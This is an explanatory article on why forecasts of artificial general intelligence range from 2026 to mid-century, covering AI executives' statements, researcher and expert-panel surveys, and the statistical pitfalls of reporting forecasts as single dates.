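# AGI timelines: why forecasts range from 2026 to mid-century, and why capability dates are hard to predict

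## What an AGI timeline forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the mental work people do. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when developers will build it or reach some stated milestone on the way. Careful forecasters assign probabilities to a range of future years, though most readers see the forecast as a single date.

In early December 2026, forecast dates for AGI range from the end of the month to the middle of the century. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave his date in an interview with TIME, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave his to The Wall Street Journal, and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports it with his definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland,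 Halstead and colleagues (2026). The furthest date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports its spring 2026 answers.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that does AI research better than the best human team | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
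| Demis Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Median LEAP expert | A commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

One executive puts the date earlier than any of these. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, company president Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

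A gap of more than twenty years would be a remarkable disagreement about one event. These people are forecasting several.

### The systems in question

Nearly all current forecasts start from language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A reasoning model is a language model that has also learned to work through a problem at length before it replies. It learns this by trial and error, with rewards for good answers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

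Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A common measure in arguments about timelines is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. In May 2026, the testing organisation METR estimated that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning it could be expected to succeed on about 80% of software tasks that take an expert about three hours. These scores don't define AGI, so a forecaster who extrapolates one must also decide what score would count as AGI.

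### What would count as arrival

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. LEAP's definition is much more exact. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term and forecasts narrower milestones: Automated Coder (AC), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Whom it must match or beat | Further conditions |
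|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | "Humans", unspecified | None |
| AGI, LEAP | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | On the market; running cost at most five times that of human labour |
| AC | Coding | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | None |
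| SAR | AI research | A company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI | None |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | None |

The charter's wording is vague. "Most" could mean 51%, and "economically valuable work", read literally, includes nursing and plumbing, which LEAP leaves out. Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview that TIME cited in January 2025. OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). That is more than a year after Altman expects a system he would call AGI, which suggests that OpenAI uses the term for something less than full automation of its own research.

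A system would fail LEAP's definition if it outperformed strong professionals in every office job except one, or if it did all the work at ten times the cost of a person. The panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that a qualifying system exists, so their date includes whatever time the panel takes to be convinced. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article words the milestone differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder standard than the 90th percentile.

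Hassabis's definition also changes between press reports. 澎湃新闻 gives it as all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, while Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* gives it as human-level cognition "across a broad range of abilities". AI could easily meet the second definition years before the first.

AC and SAR are tests of what a company would choose. A company passes the AC test when losing its AI coding tools would hurt more than losing all its engineers, though it might still employ every one of them. SAR also requires the AI to work without any human researchers, but it covers only AI research, so a system could pass and still be poor at drafting contracts. Forecasters care about this narrow skill because a company could use it to build better AI, which is why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects TED-AI to follow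 an SAR quickly.

So an SAR in 2027 does not, on the face of it, contradict LEAP's AGI in 2050, but definitions do not explain the whole gap. TED-AI is at least as demanding in skill as LEAP's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The median LEAP expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. The cost limit and the wait for a commercial product might account for a few of those years, but hardly all of them. Some of the remaining difference comes from when people answered, and the rest is real disagreement. LEAP closed its survey in May, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward in November, mainly because of a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

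### Built, released, in wide use

Altman's forecast is about a system inside OpenAI, and it could come true even if the public can't use the system or doesn't know it exists. LEAP's forecast is about a product that businesses can buy at a tolerable price.

There is a gap, which can be short, between building a system and releasing it. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems. Fried reports that OpenAI then gave the model to a limited set of organisations first, with paying subscribers to follow within days, and kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The day before the launch, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". A developer that feared misuse, or wanted to keep a research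 advantage, could hold a system back for longer.

Wide use comes later still. Companies have to buy the system, reorganise work around it and learn when to trust it, so a forecast can be right about capability and wrong about jobs or economic growth. Mowshowitz lists several events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, including the first system with a given capability, the first large effects in the physical world, the point at which AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people who agree about all of these events can still give different years for "AGI".

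### One forecast, three dates

Even with the milestone fixed, a single forecast yields more than one date. Take an invented forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2065 and divides the probability like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
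| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2045 | 16% | 88% |
| 2046–2065 | 12% | 100% |

The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027. The period 2031–2035 has a larger share, but that is only 4% a year. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2030. The mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities, is about 2034 if each long period is counted at its midpoint. The 12% in the last row accounts for nearly half the gap between 2027 and the mean, which is why forecasters seldom quote means. If the forecaster also allowed some chance that AGI never arrives, there would be no mean, but there would still be a median as long as that chance was below 50%.

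Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Expert predicts AGI in 2027" about an expert who thinks there is an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. A few months later, she tells another reporter that her median is 2030, and a second newspaper runs the headline "Expert delays AGI by three years", although none of the probabilities in her table have changed.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. The authors chose that year because it was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, were later: 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. After the group released a new forecasting model with later dates, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers ran similar stories. The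 group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, describes the errors in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Several compared the old mode with a different kind of figure, and also attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the group's website, which were then based on Lifland's assumptions.

That new figure was the model's output with every input set to its median value. Such a figure can be far from the median forecast, though it sounds like one. For example, AGI might require two steps, one after the other, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each step is two years, so a calculation with median inputs gives four. But of the nine equally likely combinations, five take ten years or more, and the true median is ten. To estimate the true median, forecasters run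 a model many times with inputs drawn at random, then take the median of the results.

Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, by roughly two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, but wrong about the starting point. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and the year in the title probably added to the confusion. Still, 2027 had been Kokotajlo's actual median from December 2022 until January 2025, and he moved it to 2028 only two months before publication.

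### Forecasts with an "if"

Many timelines are conditional. When Lifland and colleagues write that an SAR will likely arrive in 2027, they assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they urge AI companies to pause or slow down. If the companies did so and no SAR arrived in 2027, that would not prove the forecast wrong, because its condition was not met.

A forecast that assumes nobody slows development can differ a good deal from a forecast of what will actually happen. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and that the chance of a slowdown is one in four. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 60% plus 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, which is slightly below even although no one's view of the technology has changed.

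LEAP's 2050 date is also conditional, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel first estimated the chance of that happening, with a median answer of 80%, and then the year of arrival if it does. An expert who gave exactly those median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Under the same assumption, this expert gives a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, which is 60% overall. Without the assumption, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

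## The dates given by heads of AI companies

The heads of the companies trying to build AGI give the earliest dates for it. They seldom attach probabilities, and many of the dates come from interviews and podcasts, where they have only a few seconds to answer. To interpret one of these dates, a reader needs to know what the speaker meant by AGI and what date they gave last time.

### OpenAI: Altman and Brockman

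In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman gave only a loose date for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He wrote that it was possible "in a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In December 2024 he told a New York Times conference that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasted this remark with OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman now expected most of the upheaval to come from superintelligence instead of AGI, which made AGI easier to reach and less important.

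Sam Altman first gave a usable date for AGI in January 2025, when he told Bloomberg Businessweek that developers would probably build it during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. In a blog post the same month, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. He also suggested that AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025, as TIME reported. Later that year, he told the German newspaper Die Welt, in an interview that Fortune (2025) carried in English, that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". This was the latest date he expected for something stronger than AGI, so it doesn't conflict with his earlier forecast.

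In July 2026, Sam Altman said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In a TIME interview of 26 August, he said he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*). According to a Japanese report, *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), OpenAI's next model, Astra, was already working at the level of an AI research intern.

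If all these statements refer to the same milestone, Altman's date moved earlier by up to two years between January 2025 and August 2026. Some of that change may come from a different definition, because the January forecast was about AGI being developed, without saying who would judge it, and the August one was about a system that Altman himself would call AGI.

Heath interviewed Brockman for the same TIME article, and within days Brockman was speaking of AGI in the present tense. Before Astra's launch, he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that either the previous model, Astra or the model after Astra would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in some sense the AGI era had already begun (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). The passage appears in Chinese in 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*. At the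 launch briefing on 3 September, he said, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

Reporters at that launch gave different definitions of AGI. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the charter's wording about economically valuable work. A model could answer any question better than most people and still fail the charter's test, for instance because it loses track of a six-week project. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to Siegler, he also pointed out that the term no longer has contractual consequences, as it did under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI can therefore use it much more freely.

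Altman had reportedly said on a podcast a few days earlier that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term". The quotation comes from Hermes (2026), *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, an AI-written blog post that cites the Guardian, so it calls for some caution, but it is consistent with his earlier complaints about the term.

In a podcast released on 6 December, Sam Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. He gave no date, but said governments would need to limit how quickly and how far companies pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input, because he was not very confident that it would go well (Sanders (2026), *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). If governments did so, some of the dates he and others have given for later milestones would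 no longer apply.

### Anthropic: Amodei

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and forecasts "powerful AI" instead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work on a task on its own for days or weeks, and can use a computer as a remote employee would. A developer could run millions of copies, each working faster than a person. He wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer.

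That is a forecast of the earliest plausible date, so it is compatible with a median of 2028 or 2035, but news reports have often treated 2026 as the year he expects. At Davos in January 2025, he told The Wall Street Journal that he didn't know whether AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything by 2027. He said it might take longer, but not a great deal longer.

Two months later Anthropic sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI plan, which said the company expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 and cited Amodei's essay for the claim. The essay had said only that powerful AI "could" come that early, and the recommendations left out its warning that it could take much longer. The difference matters to a government deciding how urgently to act.

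In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and again that it could be considerably further. The earliest date in his forecast had therefore moved from 2026 to early 2027, a delay of up to a year over fifteen months. The following month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he put about 90% on powerful AI arriving within ten years, and that his hunch, held at roughly even odds, was one to three years. Executives rarely attach odds to their forecasts, and his leave a substantial chance that powerful AI arrives in the 2030s. The period given in Anthropic's submission has only just begun, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong.

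### Hassabis, Musk and the number of years left

In March 2025 Hassabis expected AGI, by which he means AI with the full range of human cognition, in five to ten years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that scores public predictions, still lists that forecast as pending. In 2026 he shortened it to three to five years, and then, in October, to two to three. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said (quoted in Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*).

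Headlines about this change compare the number of years remaining, which falls as time passes even if the forecast date stays the same. The midpoint fell from four years ("three to five years") to two and a half ("two to three"), an apparent cut of eighteen months. If Hassabis gave the first figure in January and the second in October, nine of those months would be due to the passing of time and the other nine to a real change of view. If he gave the first in June, the passing of time would account for only four of the eighteen months.

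Hassabis's January forecast ran from early 2029 to early 2031, and his October forecast runs from late 2028 to late 2029. The start of the range barely moved, but the end is now more than a year earlier, which means he sees fewer ways for the work to take until 2031.

By contrast, Musk, the founder of xAI, has moved his date later. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027. By August 2026 his date was the end of 2027.

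| When Musk spoke | Date he gave | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | About 21 months |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 months |
| August 2026 | End of 2027 | About 16 months |

Musk's predicted date slipped by two years between the first and last rows, which are 28 months apart. The wait he predicted shortened by about five months, which alone could suggest that he was growing more confident. AI Forecast Ledger grades the 2024 prediction as missed, and it would be hard to grade it otherwise, since Musk's test was an AI smarter than any human, not just better at some things.

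Even a good forecaster's predicted date can keep slipping. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance in each coming year, and learns nothing new, will move the median date back a year for every year the event doesn't happen. Musk could defend his record this way if he had given probabilities. But he said "probably", which implies better than even odds, so a miss counts against him, though a miss at 60% would count much less than one at 95%.

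### What they know, and what they gain

Company heads see models months before the public does, and they know which research ideas have worked and how much computing power the next training run will have. When Altman gave his year-end date in August, OpenAI already had Astra, so his forecast partly described something he could already see. This advantage should be greatest for dates a few months away and smaller for dates five years off, which depend on methods that nobody has tried yet.

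The heads of AI companies also decide how to spend the companies' money. If a chief executive expects an automated researcher and gives the project a large share of the company's computing power, the forecast becomes a little more likely to come true. Spending can be better evidence of what executives believe than interviews are, and OpenAI's spending did not quite match its chief executive's statements. 龙 reports Altman's account of early 2025, when the company worried that revenue might not grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it was buying, and expanded into consumer apps and media as a hedge. Altman now finds this absurd, because revenue grew faster than anyone expected. Yet he was writing at the time that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The company's managers were apparently less certain about the business than he sounded about the technology.

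Inside knowledge of a model is also a poor guide to its effects on the world. Altman knew GPT-4 better than almost anybody, but he recalled on David Senra's podcast in August 2026 that when OpenAI released it in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry at once. People went on buying from the same companies and working in the same way. He blamed the economy's inertia and said that everyone had been too optimistic about the timing, according to the Chinese site Huxiu.

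The heads of AI companies have private information, but they also have reasons to sound optimistic. Futurism observed that Altman's January 2025 post suited OpenAI's pitch to investors, which was that the company could deliver hugely valuable AI if it got more money and computing power. A near date also helps with hiring, since talented researchers may be more willing to take a hard job if they think the next two years will be decisive. It helps with lobbying too, because officials have more reason to act quickly if they expect powerful AI soon. In the same submission that gave its 2026–27 date, Anthropic asked the US government for tighter controls on chip exports and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

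Even if every executive is sincere, they are a self-selected group, because people who think AGI is a century away don't usually found companies to build it. Hassabis and Altman were committed to the goal long before today's models existed, so their belief in AGI does not come only from what they have seen inside their companies. This self-selection also makes the executives' agreement with one another weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

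Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's forecasts, has challenged Musk's in particular. In April 2024 he offered Musk a million-dollar bet that AI would not be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. Musk did not take it, and Marcus would have won. Marcus criticized Musk's predictions again in September 2026 in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. His criticism is strong here because Musk missed his date, replaced it with another nearly as far away, and lost no money.

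Executives profit from predicting early dates for AGI, which makes their forecasts less informative. But this motive doesn't show whether the forecasts are too early or too late, so it doesn't follow that AGI must be further away than they say.

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and then hears an executive say that it will. If the executive would say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the reader should raise the estimate to 50%. If the executive would say it 90% of the time in either case, because investors like to hear it, the statement carries no information and the estimate should stay at 40%. The reader should go below 40% only if they think the executive is more likely to promise AGI when it is far off than when it is close. That could be true of a company whose research had stalled and whose cash was running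 out, but the reader would need separate evidence for it.

If a reader who had simply adopted Altman's date discounts it because of his motives, the new forecast depends on the rest of the evidence, and is later if that evidence points later. Motives can also lead a company to suggest later dates. For example, a company that fears strict regulation may play down what its systems will soon do.

Whether executives' dates tend to be too early or too late has to be judged from their past predictions. AI Forecast Ledger has graded three predictions about 2025 by company heads: Musk's, Amodei's on AI-written code and Altman's on agents in the workforce. It counts all three as missed, each because the executive expected too much too soon. The sample is small and biased, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions. It gives some reason to add time to an executive's date, but far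 less than the two decades needed to match the later forecasts.

Unlike other forecasters, executives can also influence what counts as success. OpenAI has a five-level scale for AI, running from chatbots to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. Altman said in January 2025 that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He presented the levels as a way to be more specific about progress, which is reasonable, but an executive could also announce AGI at any of the five levels and find people who agree.

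In the same interview he described an OpenAI model's score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles whose makers had set 85% as a pass. PYMNTS ran this under a headline about passing the "AGI threshold". François Chollet, who designed the test, had already said that passing it did not amount to AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes a similar but broader shift in the meaning of the term, which was once confined to technical papers.

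### OpenAI's March 2028 goal

In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second is a target rather than a prediction, though news reports often list it among AGI forecasts. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, and it is a bad one if events given a 70% chance happen only 30% of the time. A goal is meant to organise work, so a manager may choose a date she expects to miss, because a team that aims for March 2028 and finishes that December may still be faster than one that aimed for December. Another manager, worried about investors, may choose a date she is nearly certain to meet. Neither is being dishonest, but an outsider who sees only "March 2028" can't tell, for example, whether it is OpenAI's median estimate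 for the automated researcher or a date the company thinks it has a 20% chance of meeting.

The goal still shows that OpenAI considers an automated researcher feasible within about two and a half years of the announcement, and that it will put people and computing power behind the attempt. An outsider can turn this into a forecast by checking how often the company meets such goals. The only result so far is OpenAI's own report, in September 2026, that it met the first goal on time. That is mildly encouraging for the second, but OpenAI set the test and judged the result itself. The second step may also be much larger than the first, even though OpenAI has allowed only eighteen months for it, because an intern works on tasks that somebody else has chosen, while a researcher must also decide which questions are worth asking.

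## Surveys of researchers and trained forecasters

Most respondents to AGI surveys don't run AI companies, and they usually give probabilities, so their forecasts are easier to interpret than an executive's remark on a podcast. The best-known surveys come from LEAP and from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled published AI researchers since 2016. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, also publishes a continuously updated estimate. The central dates from these sources range from 2030 to 2116.

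### Published AI researchers

Polls of this kind predate today's language models. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues and has kept its questions almost identical each time. Its main milestone has the same name as Müller and Bostrom's. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines AI Impacts' version as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are instructed to think about "feasibility, not adoption", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*.

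In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave this milestone a 50% chance by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which surveyed 2,778 respondents in October 2023, put the date at 2047. That thirteen-year shift took place in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If most respondents had been extrapolating a long-run trend, one more year of data should not have moved their answers so far. It seems more likely that many of them had no worked-out forecast and were reacting to products they had just tried.

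The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would reach the milestone by 2027, only about four years away, so they did not dismiss the early dates. A newspaper that reports "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" leaves this out.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates had moved earlier again. Publication took so long that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still cited 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, although those answers were by then two and a half years old.

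Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to address this by hiding the topic in the invitation, paying respondents and sending many reminders, and in 2023 it also looked up demographic details of people who had not responded, to see whether they differed from those who had. A similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

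These precautions make a large bias less likely but can't rule one out, since people with the same job and nationality can still disagree about AGI. Even the direction of any bias in the timelines is unclear. Sceptics may have ignored the survey because they found the subject silly, and some staff at AI companies, who might have given early dates, may have been too busy to answer.

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

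A bigger problem comes from the wording. AI Impacts picks some respondents at random and asks them about occupations instead of tasks. Their milestone is "full automation of labor", which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* sets the dates for a 50% chance side by side:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
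|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers contradict each other. An occupation is a set of tasks, or one very complicated task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The occupations date should therefore be no later than the tasks date, but it is about seventy years later or more. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should hold much the same opinions, so the difference must come mainly from the questions.

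Nobody has established why the wording has such a large effect. "Task" may suggest something short and well specified, like translating a page or writing a function, while "occupation" suggests all the judgement and responsibility of being a surgeon or a head teacher. "Full automation of labor" also sounds like a world in which nobody works, so respondents may have added decades for law, politics and habit even though the question was about what would be possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes that mistake when it explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The 2023 question was about when all occupations would become fully automatable.

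Most reports quote only 2047 from the survey, which leaves out equally qualified researchers who gave much later answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes merging the answers to both questions into one forecast, though with only moderate confidence that this is an improvement. A merged date would fall between 2047 and 2116, but it would average two incompatible answers. If one of the questions misled people, averaging would keep half of the error.

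The same analysis states with much more confidence that reports should show how widely individual answers vary. A combined date can also depend on how the answers are combined. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer for the full automation of labour in the 2016 survey was 100 years, or 2116, but the published forecast was 2136. AI Impacts produces such forecasts by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves, so very late dates pull the result later than they would pull a median. That probably accounts for much of the twenty-year difference.

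AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. It asks some respondents for the probability that the milestone will arrive within a fixed number of years, and others for the number of years until that probability reaches a fixed level, such as 50%. AI Impacts has found that such choices affect the answers, although someone with a settled forecast would answer consistently either way. It therefore keeps all the versions and reports the differences.

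A small change in a question's wording can move the answer by more than all the progress in AI between 2016 and 2023 did. This doesn't show that 2047 is too early or that 2116 is too late.

### The LEAP panel

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so a change in its forecast dates may partly reflect who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP in June 2025 to survey the same people for three years, with new questions roughly every month. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments that were mostly about geopolitics.

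The experts are a different population from the one AI Impacts surveys. Policy specialists are the largest group among the 339 experts, and only 20 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The experts' median year of 2050 comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, like the experts, gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but their median year was 2047.

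Both years assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the conditional chances by 0.8 removes that assumption, so the experts' 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the experts' 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation puts their overall median at about 2057. The superforecasters' figures imply a 40% overall chance by 2047, so their overall median is later, but how much later depends on how they spread the remaining probability.

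The date of 2057 is only approximate, and not just because of the straight line. The 80% and the 2050 are each medians across the panel, and they may come from different people. Take three invented experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives | Chance by 2050, if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2050 | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 2035 | 75% | 60% |
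| C | 90% | 2070 | 20% | 18% |

The median answers are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP, and multiplying 80% by one half gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the median of the three experts' individual forecasts for that date is 30%. With other numbers, the method could give an estimate that is too low. The institute could remove the error by calculating each panelist's overall forecast first and then taking the median.

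The panelists were also forecasting a majority vote of their own panel, which could come well after AGI. If a company began selling a qualifying system in 2040, economists might wait for evidence from several industries before accepting that it beat strong professionals in every desk job, and the vote might not pass until 2043. The institute plans to run LEAP only through 2028, so the vote is hypothetical for nearly all the years that panelists named.

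How long panelists expected such a delay to be can't be inferred from their dates alone. It probably accounts for no more than a few years, because a system that could outperform most professionals at a tolerable price would be hard to overlook.

LEAP's panelists modestly raised their average forecasts of AI's importance over nine months. In both Wave 1 and Wave 8, the institute asked them how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

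On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, some panelists apparently expect that before AI meets LEAP's definition of AGI, it will matter as much as farming did.

### The 23% chance that was not a chance

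LEAP's practice of asking about future votes caused a dispute over one of its first results. In its first survey, the institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

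Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had posted a summary, noticed that the panelists had not given those chances. One mistake, which the institute agreed to correct, was fairly minor. Panelists were choosing the scenario closest to reality, and 2030 could be closer to "rapid" than to the alternatives even without a prizewinning AI novel or a new cancer cure.

The more serious mistake was to treat a predicted vote share as a probability. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. For comparison, a pollster who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

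Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 10% chance that rapid progress happens. She expects 80% of the panel to vote for it if it does, and 17% if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is 0.10 × 80% plus 0.90 × 17%, or about 23%. Another panelist thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 65% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.30 × 65% plus 0.70 × 5%, or 23%. They give the same answer, although he considers rapid progress three times as likely as she does.

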